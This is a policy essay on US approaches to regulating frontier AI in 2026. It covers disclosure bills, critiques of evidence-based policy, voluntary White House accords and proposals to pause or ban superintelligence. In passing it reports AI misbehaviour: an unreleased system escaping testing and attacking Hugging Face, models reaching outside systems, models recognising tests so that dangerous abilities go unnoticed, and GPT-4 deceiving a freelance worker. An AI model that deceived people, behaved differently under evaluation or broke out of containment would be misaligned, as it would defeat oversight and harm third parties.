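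Disclosure also does little good unless someone in government can understand the reports. CAISI had a $15 million appropriation when Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, which would have authorized $100 million a year and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### From the House task force to the 2026 drafts

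In Congress, this way of thinking goes back at least to the 2024 House task force on AI, which Obernolte led with Ted Lieu. Its report had two main principles, to regulate AI by sector and to make policy incrementally, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Under the first, agencies that already know a field should oversee AI within it, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Under the second, members should legislate on what they understand and address the rest later, because the technology is changing too fast for any one Congress to settle the matter.

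The first principle fits frontier models badly because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it, and by then its developer has made the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. The incremental principle is easier to apply to them. Scott Franklin, who backed the June draft, said the draft "builds on" the task force, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

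Trahan made the evidence argument most fully in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She called transparency "the foundational step" and said Congress could take up many other policies once it had visibility into the models. She said the sponsors would work out the permanent rules by "putting in something quickly that will give us data". On jobs, she argued that Congress could not write sound tax or workforce policy without accurate figures, so the draft would have made employers state when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. She and Obernolte promised in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that such data would let policymakers respond "with facts instead of guesswork".

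The sponsors argue for gathering evidence first, but their proposals do not rely on evidence alone. Under their draft, licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would have judged whether each large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, and that level is a substantive limit even if a private assessor applies it. The FRONTIER Act goes further and lets the Commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

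The June draft would have reduced what the public knows in one respect, by displacing AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that the law covers start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That objection is fair, but Congress could have exempted small developers and kept the requirement for the rest. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft partly because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules, and endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption. AB 2013 would probably survive the newer bill.

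Trahan also addressed the worry that Congress would gather data and never act on it. The draft's preemption of state law would have ended after three years, which she called a "forcing function". She had in mind Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, which Congress passed without requiring a review of whether it worked. The deadline would have put pressure on developers, who would want preemption renewed and might accept new duties in exchange. But no finding would have triggered a consequence, so Congress could still have ignored three years of reports showing serious danger.

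Some sponsors seem to have accepted gathering evidence first as the most they could get. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" when he cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, but in the same statement he described the bill as "only the first step", according to Rep. Obernolte's office. He wanted something that could pass this Congress. Erin Houchin argued more directly for gathering evidence, saying that the escape of OpenAI's system was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

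### The objection that the evidence is biased

Hardly anyone opposes evidence, so asking for more of it is a convenient way to oppose a bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and several colleagues urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach rooted in "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and others asked in a 2024 article that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt "highly committal policy".

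Casper and colleagues reply that a high burden of proof favors whoever gains from inaction, because nobody can observe a future harm. They say the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels made the same demand for proof.

They add that the evidence legislators see is skewed. Companies choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can readily test whether a model will make an openly bigoted remark, but subtler prejudices are harder to find and often remain after training removes the open ones. A run of good results can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Much of the field also depends on the industry.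 Most computer science professors in one study had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The 2024 article had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not list, including a Meta vice president.

Selective disclosure is the most telling point and the one Congress can do most about. The authors' company ties are a reason to read their article carefully, but do not show that it is wrong. Nearly all the biases on the list would make AI look safer than it is, but some probably work the other way. A company can gain from a reputation for building something formidable, and some charities pay researchers specifically to look for catastrophic risks. Much of the alarming material in the California report comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because people sometimes ask for more evidence when there isn't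 much, as with gene splicing in the 1970s.

### Fifteen measures, and how much the critics concede

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they treat it as a reason to adopt process rules, as Hawley and Blumenthal do with testing.

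They list 15 measures of this kind. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine would require developers to put things on record:

- registration of each frontier model with the government
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessments
- independent risk assessments
- plans to reduce risks to society
- monitoring after release
- security measures
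- the computing power the developer uses and where it is
- procedures for shutting a model down

The remaining five would open these records to officials and, with redactions, to the public; let courts compare a defendant's records with its competitors'; label AI-generated content; protect whistleblowers; and make developers report serious incidents. In February 2025, by their count, the United States had only the institute and partial proposals on registration and computing power. The June 2026 draft would have added published risk plans, outside assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and written the institute into law.

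Supporters of this approach want the law to require written records because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep them. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put safety worries in an email, since an opposing lawyer may one day read it to a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case about the Pinto's fuel tank, the plaintiffs used Ford's internal documents against it. A careful company that writes down its doubts therefore takes a legal risk that a careless one avoids. If every developer has to keep the same records, and courts can compare them, the careless company will have to explain its conduct.

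Some critics complain that all this is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. That answer is persuasive for three or four very rich companies but less so for a new competitor. Other critics fear that the records will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, as evidence is meant to do.

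Read alongside the California report, their paper looks less like an attack on evidence-based policy than its title suggests. Both call for outside assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and both use tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on a reporting bill would get the same advice from either. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report, for discussions, and he and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report.

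The two camps still differ on how far to trust developers, and on who must prove what before Congress imposes a substantive limit. Neither specifies how much evidence would justify such a limit. A statute could name in advance a test result that would trigger a restriction, much as developers do in their own safety frameworks. Without such a trigger, a legislator who never wants limits and one who wants them soon can both vote to gather evidence first, and they will discover their disagreement only when the evidence arrives.

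### What disclosure cannot reveal

A developer can disclose only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues write in the California report that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology and its risks. If a company hasn't tested a model for some danger, it has no result to publish, and readers of its report may assume the danger is absent. A duty to publish can make this worse, because a company that must reveal every alarming result has a reason to run fewer tests, unless the law also requires specific ones.

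Disclosure can fail even when the developer has looked for dangers. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could then see what they had left out. This would help with facts that a company conceals, but not with a danger that the framework never mentions.

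An honest company can still publish falsely reassuring test results, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may therefore go unnoticed before release. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, raises a related doubt about the June draft. If a model caused harm, investigators would probably begin with the company's own documents, which might not mention a risk that was hard to foresee.

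Independent researchers are the best remedy for this blind spot. Thousands of them, with far more varied backgrounds than any company's staff, will try things the developer never thought of. But they can examine only the models they can access. OpenAI was still testing the system that attacked Hugging Face, so a safe harbor for users of public models would not have helped expose it. Bommasani and colleagues want oversight to also cover internal testing, and they point to biosecurity, where the rules govern dangerous laboratory research whether or not it leads to a product.

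## The case for restraint and voluntary commitments

Some powerful people in Washington want Congress to pass no new AI mandates for now, including laws meant only to gather evidence. Senator Ted Cruz often points out that the American and European economies were about the same size in the early 1990s and that the American economy is now about 50% larger. He largely credits America's light regulation of the internet, and he wants the same approach for AI. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hinder their products.

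Cruz does not oppose every safety law, since he joined the September 2026 talks about a duty of care. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz also blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

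The administration has also favored restraint. The White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In later legislative proposals, the White House (2026) advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new rulemaking body for AI.

### Rules that test the wrong thing

Legislators who barely understand a technology may write rules that measure the wrong thing. Researchers at LawAI call this the "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule relies on a proxy that stops tracking what the drafters cared about, and the rule becomes useless or even harmful. Better training methods already weaken compute thresholds. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) also warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining, the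 long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Developers were meanwhile finding that a model also improves if it spends more computation "reasoning" before each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

In the early 2000s, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, advised organizations to require complicated passwords and frequent password changes. People responded with predictable tricks, such as adding a 1 at the end. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, though many organizations went on enforcing the old version. NIST could do this on its own because the advice was only guidance. If Congress had put the advice in a statute, changing it would have taken another act of Congress.

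The argument is strongest against fixed technical tests and has little force against a duty to report accidents, which requires no theory of what makes a model dangerous. Some skeptics of regulation have looked for ways to avoid the problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Drafters would then not have to guess which model will be dangerous, although the agency enforcing the law may still choose bad tests later.

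### Compliance costs and company size

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A company needs lawyers, evaluators and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so the cost is a smaller share of a large company's revenue. Some of the best evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones arrived.

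That law applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including two-person app makers, so it is a poor guide to a bill that covers a handful of developers. As a rough calculation, suppose compliance takes 30 specialists who cost $500,000 a year each, or $45 million over three years. That would be 4.5 percent of AI spending for a developer just above the FRONTIER Act's line of $1 billion over that period, and 0.15 percent for one that spends $30 billion. Compliance would be relatively easier for the largest companies to fund, as opponents claim, but even the smallest developer in the bill's top tier would spend far more on chips and engineers than on compliance.

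The money developers spend on complying with regulation may matter less than the attention it takes. Reason complains that Hawley's bills would have developers spend their time "bubble-wrapping their tools". A good safety engineer who has to fill in forms has less time for safety work.

### What a delay costs

It is hard to identify the people harmed by a delay, such as patients who would have lived had a drug arrived a year earlier. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure such losses in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After Congress required drug makers in 1962 to prove that new medicines worked, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. Peltzman blamed the law, but other researchers attribute part of the fall to a shortage of promising compounds and to greater caution after thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects.

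Drug approval is a natural comparison because the administration has considered it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in May 2026 that the White House was studying a security review for AI models like the one for drugs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The burden of a review depends on its length. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that a 90-day window before release would be a real drawback in a fast race, though they think it worth accepting. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, by Rasser's count, so mandatory reviews could easily create a backlog.

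A 30-day review that finished on time would do much less harm than opponents of drug-style approval suggest. Doctors and businesses would keep using the previous model, so they would go without the new model's improvements for a month. The developer could use the new model in its own research during the review, so the delays need not accumulate from one generation to the next.

The losses from delay are easier to see in cyber defense. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, and the June 2026 order tells federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. While a hospital waits for a model to be reviewed, its computers stay unpatched. But releasing the model also gives it to attackers, so the order provides for "trusted partners" who get it early.

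### The race with China

President Trump called off an earlier version of that order in May, about three hours before the signing ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

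The argument is that American law binds mainly American companies, so a mandate would slow them but not their Chinese rivals. Customers would then switch to Chinese models, and the United States would lose some influence over how the world uses AI without making the world any safer. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national-security think tank, gives evidence that customers could switch, since Chinese models are close behind the best American ones and cost less.

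China regulates its own companies, and since 2023 it has required security assessments of many public chatbots. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing features that let users build AI companions before new rules took effect in July. Chinese companies therefore also face regulatory burdens. But these rules concern speech and social harm, and they give no assurance that Beijing would match an American test for loss of control.

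Rasser reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He argues that foreign buyers can plan for a scheduled review, but not for a government that may cut them off without warning. He thinks a credible American certificate would even help sell American models abroad. This seems right for governments and banks, which buy cautiously, but a start-up choosing the cheapest model would probably not care about a certificate.

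### Laws already on the books

Opponents of new mandates also point out that many laws already apply to AI developers. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud statutes against people who use AI to commit those crimes. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share offering warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

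People can also sue AI developers. In 2025 Reason hoped that two lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had grown attached to chatbots would soon resolve whether developers owe a duty of care. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge allowed product-defect claims to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

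Existing law works best against people who misuse a model. It is poorly suited to loss of control, because the main hacking statute applies to someone who enters a computer intentionally. When a model breaks into another company's servers during a test that its developer thought was isolated, prosecutors may find nobody with the required intent. The victim could still sue for negligence, but the court would have to decide how careful a developer should be, with no statutory standard to apply.

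### Resilience as an alternative

The best theoretical argument for restraint comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and distinguish progress in AI models from the spread of AI through the economy. Developers may improve a model within months, but hospitals, banks and power companies take years to change how they work, and they move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society therefore has time to notice problems and adapt.

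Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to be certain of this. They argue that nobody can put a credible probability on an AI catastrophe, so Congress cannot weigh the costs and benefits of a drastic rule in the usual way. They think it should prefer policies that help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or dangerous. They mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. For instance, when someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request does not reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent emails when they arrive.

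Narayanan and Kapoor oppose rules that restrict who may build powerful models. They argue that such rules are hard to enforce and concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure does more damage. A country that relied on such rules would also be unprepared if somebody built a dangerous model anyway. But they favor whistleblower protections and better monitoring of AI failures, which puts them close to the people who want Congress to gather evidence first.

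The events of 2026 expose a gap in the theory, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offered no protection against the unreleased system that attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security, such as tighter permissions and better monitoring, would have contained the system. That may well be true, but somebody still has to make sure developers take these measures. Resilience also works better against some threats than others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within a day, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best.

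### The June order and the export letter

So far, the administration has practiced restraint by asking developers to cooperate instead of requiring them to. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the postponed order as Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not extend the test to biological weapons or loss of control.

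The order binds federal agencies, because the president directs them, but it places no duty on developers. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump also cited no specific statute for the framework. Axios notes that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to make developers report their safety tests, a move that Republicans and the industry called an overreach.

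Ten days later, on June 12, the government did bind a developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary about it. Bailey (2026) notes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that weaker models, public since October 2025, had the same flaw.

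Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department has long sent exporters letters informing them that a particular sale needs a license, but Just Security, a law journal, calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. It is unclear whether the act applies when a foreigner types a question to a model that stays on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. Its lawyers invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great importance.

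Free-market writers can reasonably cite this episode in favor of restraint, since officials used their power over releases hastily and on thin evidence. But the government stopped a model even though Congress had passed no safety mandate. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that the country needs clear lines of authority that establish who decides, on what evidence and with what recourse.

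### Approval without a statute

Some observers think the voluntary system has already become a licensing system. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models in June at the government's request, according to Bailey. Axios reported in July that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received "nods" from the government before wide release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, wrote that companies could not release their most advanced models without a call from the commerce secretary.

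The White House denied having approved or disapproved OpenAI's release. That is legally correct, because no statute or order required OpenAI to ask permission. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor, so its cooperation was not entirely voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive".

Under this arrangement, whether it is called approval or cooperation, a developer cannot look up the standard it has to meet or appeal a refusal that was never formally issued. Even people who distrust officials therefore have a reason to want a statute.

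### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
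- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty and, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it. The same day, Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but places no requirements on developers.

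In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. They also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents.

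Emil Michael, a defense official and vice chair of the force, is to build the system through which developers report breaches and hacks. Rasser recounts that Michael had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". A company might hesitate to volunteer bad news to an official who has insulted its chief executive, particularly when no law limits how he may use the information.

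On December 3 the force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for finishing the audits.

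These dates are the best argument for the voluntary route. If the companies keep them, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing the accord, far sooner than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would allow. The weakness is that an auditor hired on December 31 might examine everything or very little. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

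### How well companies have kept earlier promises

The accord has a precedent in the promises that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 to test their models, protect them against theft and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. A company could protect its weights well and still score poorly if it disclosed nothing about its security, but outsiders have little reason to be reassured by a promise they cannot check.

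Companies have a mixed record of keeping individual promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. The magazine *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team. At a summit in Seoul that month, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI produced a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August.

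Companies have kept some other commitments better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the center has carried out more than 40 evaluations, by Rasser's count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have publicly disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, though no federal law required it. But the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Companies seem to keep easy promises, such as giving testers access, more reliably than promises that take computing power or time away from their products.

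The Federal Trade Commission could help enforce voluntary commitments, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. To win such a case, it would have to show what the company had promised, and a phrase as vague as "robust internal controls" makes a violation hard to prove. A company could also withdraw a promise openly, which would not be deceptive.

Presidential policy is not much more durable. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it, which also ended the duty to report safety tests. A president could revoke the June 2026 framework in a day, and a phone call from Sacks nearly stopped it in May. Supporters of restraint can answer that policy made under uncertainty should be easy to change, but a president can change it for reasons unrelated to evidence about AI.

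Some of the companies under the voluntary system want something firmer. The accord acknowledges that turning its terms into law may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". In June, while its models were switched off, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

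## The case for halting the most advanced development

Some members of Congress want frontier developers to stop work on their most advanced models before anyone writes detailed rules for them. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He asked Congress to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at most intellectual work. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech had no legal effect (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when he is due to chair the health and labor committee. He could then hold hearings on AI, but the bill would probably go back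 to Commerce.

Four days after the speech, Senator Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to Chinese buyers. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she presented the pause as a matter of national security. In *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026), she wrote that the government needed to put guardrails on AI "Now. Not in a year or two."

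### What would have to stop

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers building or deploying any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An earlier summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. That wording might have outlawed products already on sale, since current models match professionals at many tasks.

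The pause would start at once and cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above that figure, so the pause would also cover systems much less advanced than those of late 2026. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

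Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Read literally, this could be the most sweeping part of the bill, because it might cover models that have already been released. In a test before its release, GPT-4 deceived a freelance worker by claiming to be visually impaired, to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the department to watch for.

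The language on self-modification applies most directly to automated AI research, in which models help design their successors. A pause defined by training computation would not by itself stop a developer from using existing models to look for better training methods. The draft SAFE AI Act addresses that problem separately, with provisions on how fast capabilities grow.

In March 2026, Sanders announced a second bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The ban would limit the growth of computing power for every use, including harmless ones, but it would not stop companies from training models in existing data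 centers or releasing finished models.

The idea is nonetheless popular, partly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as electricity bills and water. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, are on the same side of the issue.

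### The campaigns behind the bills

The demand for a halt began outside Congress. In March 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed a letter asking laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would apply to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed one.

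In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind that letter, published a shorter statement asking for a ban on superintelligence. The signers wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also signed.

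Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most uncompromising case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it, because training rewards a model's behavior without letting anyone choose the goals behind it. They say a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people could not stop it or try again. They would outlaw research toward superintelligence by treaty and suggest international monitoring of any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

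A person can support a ban without sharing their near-certainty. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill because he is uncertain about the outcome, saying superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Who has to prove what

Most binding duties let a developer proceed unless somebody finds a violation or a danger, whereas a halt stops the work until somebody shows that it is safe. Unanswered questions about safety therefore keep the work on hold. Pre-release approval reverses the burden of proof for release but leaves the company free to train the model and use it internally. Supporters of a halt want to reverse it for training too, because a system that escaped during development would do damage before any release.

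The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when the facts are well known. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to justify any restriction on a chemical already in use. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, although asbestos was well known to cause cancer. With new drugs, the burden falls on the maker, who must show that a drug is safe and works before it can go on the market.

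Sanders accepts that the fears may be "misplaced" but says he would "rather be safe than sorry". He compares AI to a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In both examples, officials act after the harm, which is the approach he wants to avoid. Better examples would be the American rules that require a laboratory test before a children's toy is sold and a permit before a restaurant opens. But those rules support testing and licensing rather than a halt, since nobody stopped all toy-making until the laboratories were ready.

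Supporters of a halt need two further claims to justify it. The factual claim is that the next models might cause irreversible harm, which nobody can currently rule out. The moral claim is that anyone who creates such a risk for other people must first show that it is acceptably small. The companies have partly conceded the moral claim. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and Meta and Anthropic made similar promises, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. But under those promises, each company judges its own safeguards.

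The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precautionary rules because inaction carries risks too. If ignorance is a reason not to build a technology, it is also a reason not to forgo one that might cure diseases. Supporters of a halt can answer that a society can resume development after a needless pause but cannot undo its own extinction. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but resuming development later would not help patients who die during the pause.

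### Whether anyone could show safety

The proposals differ on what should end a halt. Under the 2025 statement, the condition is scientific consensus. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when a department was ready, even if researchers had learned nothing more about controlling AI. The data center moratorium would end when Congress decided to end it.

Scientific consensus is the closest of these conditions to a test of safety, and the hardest to apply. A few determined dissenters could block it indefinitely, or officials could declare it after choosing agreeable experts. Nuclear regulators have a more exact goal, which is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, because researchers cannot list all the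 ways a model might fail, and tests that can reveal a dangerous ability cannot prove that none exists.

Supporters see this as the reason to stop, while opponents see a halt as effectively a permanent ban. California's experience with nuclear power gives the opponents some support. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Nearly half a century later, the government still had not approved one and the ban remained in force.

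A readiness condition is easier to meet, but it gives officials much control over how long the pause lasts. Few federal agencies are ever "fully staffed". A president could end the pause within months by appointing allies and issuing minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous, until the government had a way to review such experiments. That pause lasted more than three years. A halt that long in frontier AI development would span several generations of models.

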